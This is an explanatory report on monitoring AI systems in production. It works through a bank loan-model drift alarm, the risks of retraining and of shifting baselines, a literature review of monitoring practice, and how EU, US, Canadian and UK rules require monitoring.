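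Figures from live systems are easier to find for ordinary cloud software. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a company where more than ten thousand rules produced about 300,000 alerts a day. A learned filter cut this to about 15,000, which is still about ten a minute, so another program grouped the remaining alerts and selected those that needed an engineer. The system also proposed over 300 changes to the rules, and engineers adopted nearly 100. Correcting a bad rule is probably a more lasting fix than filtering its alerts, because a filter leaves the rule in place.

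Teams may become more likely to ignore AI monitoring alerts as they add alerts for fairness, privacy, security and policy violations to those for drift. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) warns that repeated alerts with no clear action lead some teams to ignore or disable their monitors.

### Following one alarm

Suppose the bank's loan model normally refuses 20% of applications. In one week it refuses 23% of 3,500 applications, and the monitor raises an alarm. Chance alone would almost never produce a rise that large.

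1. **Confirm the data.** The engineer on call checks that the monitor counted each application once and used the right baseline. The bank's own records also show 805 refusals, so the rise is real.
2. **Find the affected group.** Breaking the figures down by source shows that the model still refuses 20% of the 2,800 applicants from branches and the website. Among the 700 who applied through car dealers, the rate has risen to 35%.
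3. **Compare with recent changes.** The model and its threshold are the same as last month. But the dealers installed new software on the day the rise began, and it leaves the field for years in the current job blank. The bank's code turns a blank into a zero, so the model treats every dealer's customer as newly hired.
4. **Judge the harm.** Staff obtain the missing figures and score the applications again. The model would have accepted 105 of the people it refused, which is 15 a day.
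5. **Choose a response.** The bank sends dealers' applications to loan officers until it has repaired the feed, and contacts the 105 people.

Rolling back the model would not have helped, because the old version would have received the same zeros. The right response depends on the cause as well as the harm.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | The harm is small or uncertain, and somebody has a date to look again | Nobody looks again |
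| Restrict use | The harm is limited to one group or task | Staff can't keep up with the extra cases |
| Roll back | A recent update caused the problem | Old faults return |
| Repair | A data feed, setting or rule is wrong | Temporary fixes pile up |
| Retrain | The right answers have changed, and reliable new examples exist | The model learns from bad data |
| Retire | The system can't meet its minimum standard at a reasonable cost | People lose a service they depend on |

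Temporary fixes are tempting because they work quickly. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues about a model that failed to recognise various spellings of the Egyptian president's name. Retraining would have meant relabelling the data, so the engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. Such rules accumulate, and another engineer thought removing old ones was too risky, even after the model had improved.

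Recalibration is a milder alternative to retraining and needs fewer labelled cases. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, which concerns diabetic kidney disease, recommends starting with recalibration and moving to partial or full retraining only if necessary. The simplest kind adds the same amount to every prediction on the log-odds scale. If patients with a predicted risk of 10% deteriorate 15% of the time, the correction turns 10% into 15% and 30% into about 40%. This correction keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it can't help a model that has become worse at distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

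### Who decides, and what they record

The engineer on call should be able to confirm the data and impose an easily reversed restriction without waiting for a committee, because each day of delay would mean another 15 wrong refusals. The system's named owner can then decide whether to repair the system or roll it back. A wider group should decide whether to retrain or retire it, because either choice may change who gets a loan or which patients get attention. For medical AI, *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* recommends that data scientists, clinicians and ethics experts decide together whether to retrain, recalibrate or change how staff work.

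People need to decide much of this before the first alarm. A participant in NIST's workshops, quoted by Rao and colleagues, found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* suggests that each health system choose two or three conditions that automatically prompt a review, such as a sustained loss of calibration, and have a standing group coordinate the response. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* says that organisations should agree in advance which changes they will allow and how they will test them. The severity of the response should depend on the risk, as *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends for hospitals.

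Hospitals seem to be some way from this. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* and found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic centres. One interviewee described a laboratory computer system, not itself an AI model, that gave wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice. An AI model could easily have been using those results as input.

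The bank's record of an alarm should contain:

- the measure, its value, the limit and the time
- who investigated, what they checked and which group they found affected
- the cause, or a statement that nobody found one
- the decision, who made it and why
- who was harmed and what the bank did for them
- the evidence that the response worked, and any new limit or baseline

In the example, the engineer would close the alarm only after the dealers' refusal rate had returned to about 20% and a new check for blank fields was in place. The team should also record false alarms. Naveed and colleagues, in their review of 94 sources, suggest adjusting limits using confirmed and dismissed alarms, together with a sample of cases that raised no alarm. The sample is essential because a team that learns only from its false alarms will keep raising its limits and never discover the problems it has missed.

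### The risks of automatic retraining

One of Owens and colleagues' interviewees said that when predictions move outside their limits, the team likes to try retraining. A program could do this automatically, but that would not explain why the predictions had moved.

Suppose nobody had noticed the dealers' blank fields, and a year later the bank retrained its model on that year's loans. Many borrowers recorded as having zero years in their job would have had steady work and repaid. The new model would therefore treat a very short time in a job as hardly a warning sign, and underestimate the risk of lending to people who really had just been hired. The refusal rate might return to normal, which would stop the alarm without fixing the fault. Bad data can last that long. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues about an input in which half the values had been missing for a "long time".

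A model's effects can also distort the data used to retrain it. In the earlier hospital example, 40 of 100 patients with alerts would have deteriorated without extra treatment, but doctors reduced the number to ten. A model retrained on those records would estimate such patients' risk at 10%. If the hospital sends alerts only above 20%, it would stop sending them for these patients, and if doctors relied on the alerts, 40 in 100 would deteriorate again. The next round of retraining would bring the alerts back. Real training data would mix old and new records, making this cycle less distinct, but the model would still underestimate the risk of the patients it helps most.

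It is safer to automate the training but not the release. Shankar and colleagues found that engineers whose models retrained on a schedule still reviewed the results themselves and supervised each step as a new version went to a larger share of users. The bank could also block retraining while a data alarm is open, and test the old and new models on the same recent cases with verified answers. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that when each site retrains separately, two copies of what seems to be the same system can behave differently, so a doctor who works at two hospitals might get different advice about similar patients.

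### When a new baseline hides a decline

After retraining, a team normally needs a new baseline, because the old one describes a different model. But if each version is compared only with the one before, small losses can add up. Suppose a bank accepts any new version whose accuracy is no more than one percentage point below the previous version's. If accuracy starts at 90% and each new version loses 0.8 points, every version passes, and after ten of them accuracy is 82%.

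The same thing can happen without retraining if a monitor adopts the latest data as its baseline after every alarm. This stops it from repeating the same alarm for weeks, but if nobody has checked the quality of the new behaviour, any fault in it becomes part of the baseline.

The bank can prevent this by keeping a fixed minimum alongside the changing baseline. Some of the engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues used service-level objectives, which are commitments to a minimum standard, such as 95% accuracy for an image classifier. A new baseline is reasonable when people understand why conditions changed and have checked that the system still meets the minimum. If the bank starts lending to students, for example, its old mix of applicants is no longer a useful comparison, but its limit on wrong refusals can stay the same.

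### The November 2026 review

Naveed and colleagues' review is the broadest survey of how organisations monitor working AI systems. The researchers searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 results from Google. They found 7,186 results, kept the 60 that met their criteria, and added 34 more by following citations. The 94 sources are 37 academic publications and 57 others, including 39 websites for monitoring tools. Sixteen are studies of practitioners, and the other 78 present a monitoring approach or tool.

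| Evaluation of the approach or tool | Academic publications | Other sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Offline or in a controlled setting | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

Nine live evaluations is a low number, especially as the review accepted only approaches that practitioners had developed or used. Most of the 45 sources with no formal evaluation are company websites that sell or explain a product, and a company may have tested its tool without publishing the results there. A third of the academic publications tested their approach in live production. The evidence is thinner for generative AI, since 33 of the 50 sources that cover it are tool websites. Some of these mention thousands of customers, but that doesn't show that the tools' alarms are accurate.

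No source covered the whole system, which makes the causes of faults hard to find. In the bank's example, a monitor covering only the model would have shown the increase in refusals but not the dealers' new software. The most frequently reported difficulty, mentioned by 31 sources, was finding the cause of a fault across several components. Thirty mentioned unclear responsibilities or missing skills, and only ten offered any help with these problems.

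Alarm quality received more attention. Fifteen sources reported problems with it and 19 addressed some part of them, but the researchers still list repeated alarms, false alarms and the choice of thresholds as unsolved. The only automated responses they found were blocking unacceptable outputs and retraining. Neither would have been the right response to the blank fields.

The researchers recommend generating first drafts of monitors from a description of the system, tracing faults across its parts, and checking indirect signals against real outcomes. They also want a catalogue that matches causes to responses, more tests in realistic conditions, and clearer ownership. To test a monitor, they suggest introducing faults deliberately and seeing whether it finds the source. For example, the bank could blank out a field in a test copy of its system and time how long staff take to trace the fault.

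The review covers only English-language sources and leaves out websites whose terms restrict research use. The researchers did not formally assess the sources' quality or verify their claims, and two researchers each extracted data from half of the sources. The counts therefore reflect what people have published about monitoring and are a less certain guide to what companies do privately.

### Is wider monitoring worth the cost?

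Participants in NIST's workshops worried about the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", particularly for agents that work on long tasks and for checks that need a person. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept higher running costs or slightly weaker models to keep agents monitorable. In the 2025 survey, practitioners mentioned the costs of storage, computing and labelling, and the time they spent learning and adjusting tools.

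Sampling answers part of this objection. Suppose a language model grades the bank's 100,000 daily replies to customers at one cent each. Grading them all costs $1,000 a day, but grading a random 1,000 costs $10 and still measures an 80% success rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. However, if one reply in 10,000 reveals another customer's details, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of that day's ten leaks. The bank could run a cheap rule on every reply, such as a search for account numbers that don't belong to the recipient, and use the language model only on the sample.

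The critics are largely right about staff time, which is harder to reduce. A measure that takes almost no computation can still lead to hours of investigation, as the 20 false alarms a day show. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring of radiology AI as often manual, inconsistent and resource-intensive, so a hospital with little monitoring may already be putting a lot of effort into it. A few well-chosen measures with a planned response are probably a better use of staff time than a large dashboard.

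### Privacy

Monitoring can require an organisation to keep the records that people least want kept, such as conversations with a therapy app. Rao and colleagues describe two common responses. One is to publish or share only aggregate figures, and the other is to keep the monitoring inside the organisation that already holds the data, with other safeguards.

A monitor can raise many alarms from combined figures alone, but explaining them often requires reading individual records. The bank could have detected its rise in refusals from daily counts, but staff had to open individual applications to find the zeros. Keeping the data in-house avoids sending it to another company, but employees can still read it. Automatically removing names and addresses also protects privacy only partly. Rao and colleagues cite research on chatbot conversations in which tools for detecting personal information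 mostly missed sensitive sexual content.

Privacy is therefore a strong objection to keeping every full record indefinitely, but a much weaker one to counting refusals by branch. The bank could keep the counts for years but delete the text of customers' letters after, say, 60 days. Until then, staff could open a letter only by citing the number of an open alarm. For loans, the bank would also need to keep each score and a coded identifier until it knew whether the borrower had repaid. Some slow faults would appear only after the bank had deleted the letters that could explain them, so the retention period should depend on how long such faults usually take to appear.

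## What monitoring do laws and regulators require?

Laws or regulators require some organisations to monitor their AI systems. But as of December 2026, few of these requirements are specific, enforceable and in force. The table compares four sets of rules.

| | EU AI Act | US federal agencies | Banks in Canada and the US | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk systems, such as credit scoring | High-impact uses | Canada: models, including AI. US: quantitative models, but not generative AI or agents | AI that legally counts as a medical device |
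| Who must monitor | The provider, with information from the deployer | The agency that uses the system | The bank, even if a vendor built the model | Mainly the manufacturer |
| Records | Monitoring plan, technical documents, logs | Impact assessment, monitoring records, inventory entry | Model inventory, reviews | Complaints, design changes, corrections |
| Reports | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | A yearly inventory | No fixed deadline for reporting a model's decline | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, normally within 30 days |
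| Enforcement | Fines, and orders to withdraw a system | Agencies must stop uses that don't comply, but face no fines | Canada: supervisory pressure. US: only for broken laws or unsafe practices | Warning letters, recalls, court action |
| Start date | Mostly December 2027 or August 2028 | April 2026 | Canada: May 2027. US: April 2026 | Already in force |

### What the EU AI Act asks of providers and deployers

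Article 72 of the AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system mainly responsible for monitoring it. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. The provider must describe how it will do this in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation that authorities can inspect.

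The Act doesn't name any measures or thresholds. One provider of a loan model might track only average accuracy, while another might also track wrong refusals in each age group. Both could present a well-organised plan, but only the second would notice if the model started wrongly refusing more older applicants.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and pass relevant information to the provider. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Deployers' reports could give the provider some of the information about outcomes that it usually lacks.

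The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for a lender to learn which borrowers repay, although financial law may require it to keep the logs longer.

A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A fall in accuracy is not a serious incident by itself. If the accuracy of the bank's loan model dropped from 90% to 82%, its provider would have to report this only if the drop had led to one of these outcomes, such as unlawful discrimination.

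Providers must also register most stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database before releasing them, and public authorities must register their use of such systems. The database does not replace a company's own inventory, because a private bank, for example, does not have to register which of its departments use a product.

Companies that break the main duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. National authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems, other than medical devices, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it receives the incident reports for those systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the Office fine these companies for breaking any applicable part of the Act. The Office can also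 charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate with an investigation.

### The new EU dates

The same regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review explains. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The European Union says it postponed the rules mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late.

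The Commission was going to issue a binding template for monitoring plans, but it must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers of stand-alone systems three months to use it.

Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether any provider has to monitor before then. The new dates apply to the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set most of the requirements. The articles on monitoring and incident reports are in a different chapter, which the amendment didn't postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* concludes that those articles have applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. On this reading, an amendment meant to give companies more time made the articles apply to these products a year earlier than the original Act would have.

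The wording supports that conclusion, but it is hard to see what an authority could enforce, because neither the definition of a high-risk system nor the requirements that the provider is supposed to check apply yet. A provider that starts monitoring now is safe on either reading and will have a baseline when the other rules start to apply.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are also exempt until their design changes significantly, and providers can keep selling new copies of them. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption is poorly suited to drift, because a recession can make a loan model inaccurate without any change in its design. The inaccurate model would stay exempt, while a thoroughly redesigned replacement would have to meet every requirement, so some providers may put off repairs.

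### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its strictest rules cover the high-impact uses described earlier, for which agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices. Agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal.

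Under the memorandum, agencies must also monitor an AI system through testing and periodic human review that can detect changes in the system, its data or the context of its use. This requirement is unusually broad, covering nearly all the changes that can make an approved system fail, including a change of purpose. But each agency decides what to measure and how often.

If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop it. In practice, the agency largely enforces this rule itself. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work, and small, time-limited pilots can be exempt. The agency must track its waivers and publish a summary. The memorandum sets no fines and doesn't give members of the public a right to sue.

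Brookings found gaps in the risk information in the 2025 federal inventory, but those gaps predate the April 2026 deadline. They therefore show how much work remained rather than how many agencies have broken the rule. The next inventory will be better evidence of compliance.

### Bank models in Canada and the United States

Canada's guideline E-23 applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks. From 1 May 2027, the regulator OSFI will expect them to keep the model inventory described earlier and to manage each model from design to retirement. Riskier models should get more frequent and thorough review. Each institution sets its own criteria for acceptable performance and decides in advance who must be told about a breach and what they will do. OSFI can press a bank to correct weaknesses it finds during supervision, even though E-23 is not a statute.

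American bank regulators, by contrast, have loosened their approach. On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that banks had based their model controls on since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break a law or engage in unsafe practices.

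Under the guidance, banks should check whether a model still performs as expected when their products, clients or market conditions change, and should compare its outputs with real outcomes. They should do the same for a vendor's model, even if the vendor won't reveal its code or data. If managers decide a model is not important enough for full review, they should watch for conditions that would make it important. The guidance describes a model inventory as common industry practice but doesn't require one.

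The model risk management guidance that replaced SR 11-7 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The regulators plan a separate request for information about AI models (Leung, *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7*, 2026). They also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

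American regulators advise large banks on how to monitor a loan model, but have written no such advice for a language model that sorts complaints. A bank's general controls are supposed to cover that system. In Canada, guideline E-23 would probably cover both models, because it explicitly includes AI. The American exclusion is a weakness because customers of hosted language models have the least control over when a model changes.

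### Agreeing changes to a medical device in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) designed its rules for devices that stay the same after approval, according to *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025). Under those rules, a manufacturer may need new permission for a significant change, so retraining a model every time hospitals bought different scanners would be slow.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer ask once for permission for the changes it expects to make to a device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan with the original application, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*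 adds that plans include performance requirements and certain duties to notify users. The FDA's final guidance on what to put in a plan, published in August 2025, is not binding.

For the stroke program described earlier, a plan might allow the company to retrain the model on images from new scanners. The company could promise to test each new version on 1,000 scans not used in training, and to release only versions that found at least 92% of strokes overall and 90% among patients over 75. A version for children would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

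Most manufacturers of AI devices don't use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers called this a missed opportunity to improve devices. One likely reason is that a company has to predict, before its first sale, which changes it will want years later.

A change plan also covers only changes the manufacturer makes to the device. The FDA relies mainly on the manufacturer's quality system and on reports of harm to learn that a device has become less accurate because its patients have changed. The reporting form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but not for drift, which the American Hospital Association complained about in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*. The association wants the FDA to consider requiring manufacturers to do more monitoring of riskier devices.

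Manufacturers have resisted new rules, arguing that existing quality rules cover feedback, complaints and surveillance (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). Those rules do give companies a framework for a monitoring programme. But a complaints system works only if someone notices a fault, and a single doctor is unlikely to notice a gradual rise in errors.

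Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already in use. The agency has said that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much (Coleman 2025, *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*). Rules for generative AI in devices are even less settled. The FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper in August 2026 (Edwards 2026, *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation*).

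### The ECRI contract

ECRI, an American nonprofit that studies healthcare safety, announced on 3 December 2026 that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026). Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had already discussed the work at a conference on 18 November. Reports late that year said ECRI would build a national surveillance system for medical AI.

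Schabacker described the work more modestly than some later descriptions did. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI will help develop a way to evaluate devices over time and is looking for hospitals to take part. Schabacker did not give a timetable, the contract value or the names of any hospitals.

*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), a secondary summary, describes a "nationwide surveillance system" that works in real time. It says that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on dashboards. If those dates are right, a full year of results is unlikely before 2028. For now this is a research and development project, and the available accounts don't mention any new duty for hospitals or manufacturers.

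ECRI has also extended its problem-reporting network, which dates from 1972, to AI. Hospitals can report errors confidentially and free of charge, and ECRI's staff investigate them. In an ECRI survey, 9% of respondents reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Voluntary reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to measure, but not how common they are.

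### Developments in the United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's, so monitoring duties come from the rules for each sector. Since June 2025, manufacturers of medical devices in Great Britain have had to follow stricter surveillance rules, which require them to have a written plan and to report most serious incidents within 15 days. The medicines and devices regulator set up a national commission on AI in healthcare, which took evidence until February 2026 on how to keep AI safe as it changes and how to divide responsibility between companies, hospitals and staff.

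Yesil notes that draft guidance for the National Health Service would limit five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial instead of full adoption. This is a promising way to handle uncertainty if the hospitals record outcomes during the trial and someone decides at the start which results would end it.

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised financial regulators for waiting to see what AI would do, and asked for clearer guidance on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI.

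### One stroke program under EU and US rules

In the EU, the stroke program would count as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act's rules for products. It would probably also be high-risk as an emergency patient triage system, one of the stand-alone uses the Act lists.

Under the amended Act, a system in both groups follows the assessment procedure in medical device law, but it isn't clear whether the start date is December 2027 or August 2028. A cautious company would prepare for the earlier date. The Commission may relax some of the AI Act's requirements where device law gives equal protection, and it has to specify these cases by August 2027.

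In the US, the program would count as a medical device because it analyses medical images. Software that only gave doctors recommendations based on a patient's notes, and let them check the reasons for themselves, might fall outside the FDA's rules.

| Event | EU, once the high-risk rules apply | US |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the model for a new scanner | A substantial change needs a new assessment unless the original one covered it | No new application if the change follows an accepted plan |
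| Monthly counts show more missed strokes, but no known injury | The hospital informs the company. If it suspects a risk, it also tells the authorities and suspends use | The hospital has no general duty to report. The company must report a malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again |
| A patient dies after wrong advice | The company reports under medical device law, within ten days | The hospital reports within ten working days and the company within 30 days |
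| The extra errors amount to unlawful discrimination against one ethnic group | The company reports under the AI Act, normally within 15 days | The FDA's form has no category for this |

The second row is the most important for monitoring because it describes a decline caught before anyone is known to have been harmed. The EU rules require the hospital to act at that point. The FDA's reporting rules would not require a private American hospital to do so, though it could choose to. If the Department of Veterans Affairs ran the hospital, M-25-21 would probably apply as well, and the hospital would have to monitor the program whether or not anyone had been harmed.

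In either place, somebody must be able to switch the program off. Schabacker asked hospitals to answer "Who has the authority?" before introducing a tool. According to Health Data Management, that includes deciding who can override a single result, who can suspend use across a unit and who can declare the system safe again.

### Do the duties outrun the methods?

Critics can argue that these laws require something nobody yet knows how to do well. Developers have tested few monitoring methods in live use (see the previous section), so a company facing a fine may choose one that is easy to document, such as a monthly population stability index, even if it is a poor indicator of harm. Small providers would bear much of the cost. The EU's delay partly supports this argument, since the missing standards were supposed to specify how companies should comply.

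One argument for requiring monitoring is that methods can't improve without data, and companies seldom collect or share data unless they have to. For example, researchers needed official records of authorisations and recalls to study 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They linked 60 of the devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). This suggests that the first year deserves extra attention, although the share of early recalls is inflated because some devices had been authorised too recently to have later ones.

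But the same study shows how little regulators can learn from mandatory failure reports. The other 890 devices may have worked well, or nobody may have noticed their faults. Reports also rarely show how often people used a device. Suppose two stroke programs each have ten reported misses in a year, but one read 100,000 scans and the other 5,000. The second has a reported miss rate 20 times as high, but a regulator who sees only the reports can't see that difference.

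The reply is therefore convincing for only some duties. Regulators can reasonably require a provider to record each version, the number of cases and a sample of checked outcomes now, because those records will be useful whichever detection method turns out to be best. Requiring a particular test or alarm limit would be premature. The AI Act mostly leaves the method to the provider, as does M-25-21.

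However, records help improve methods only if researchers can compare them. Under the AI Act, the monitoring plan goes into documents that authorities can inspect, but Article 72 doesn't require the provider to publish the monitoring results. Public dashboards like those Yesil describes would be more useful to researchers, especially if they included the number of cases and the version of each device.
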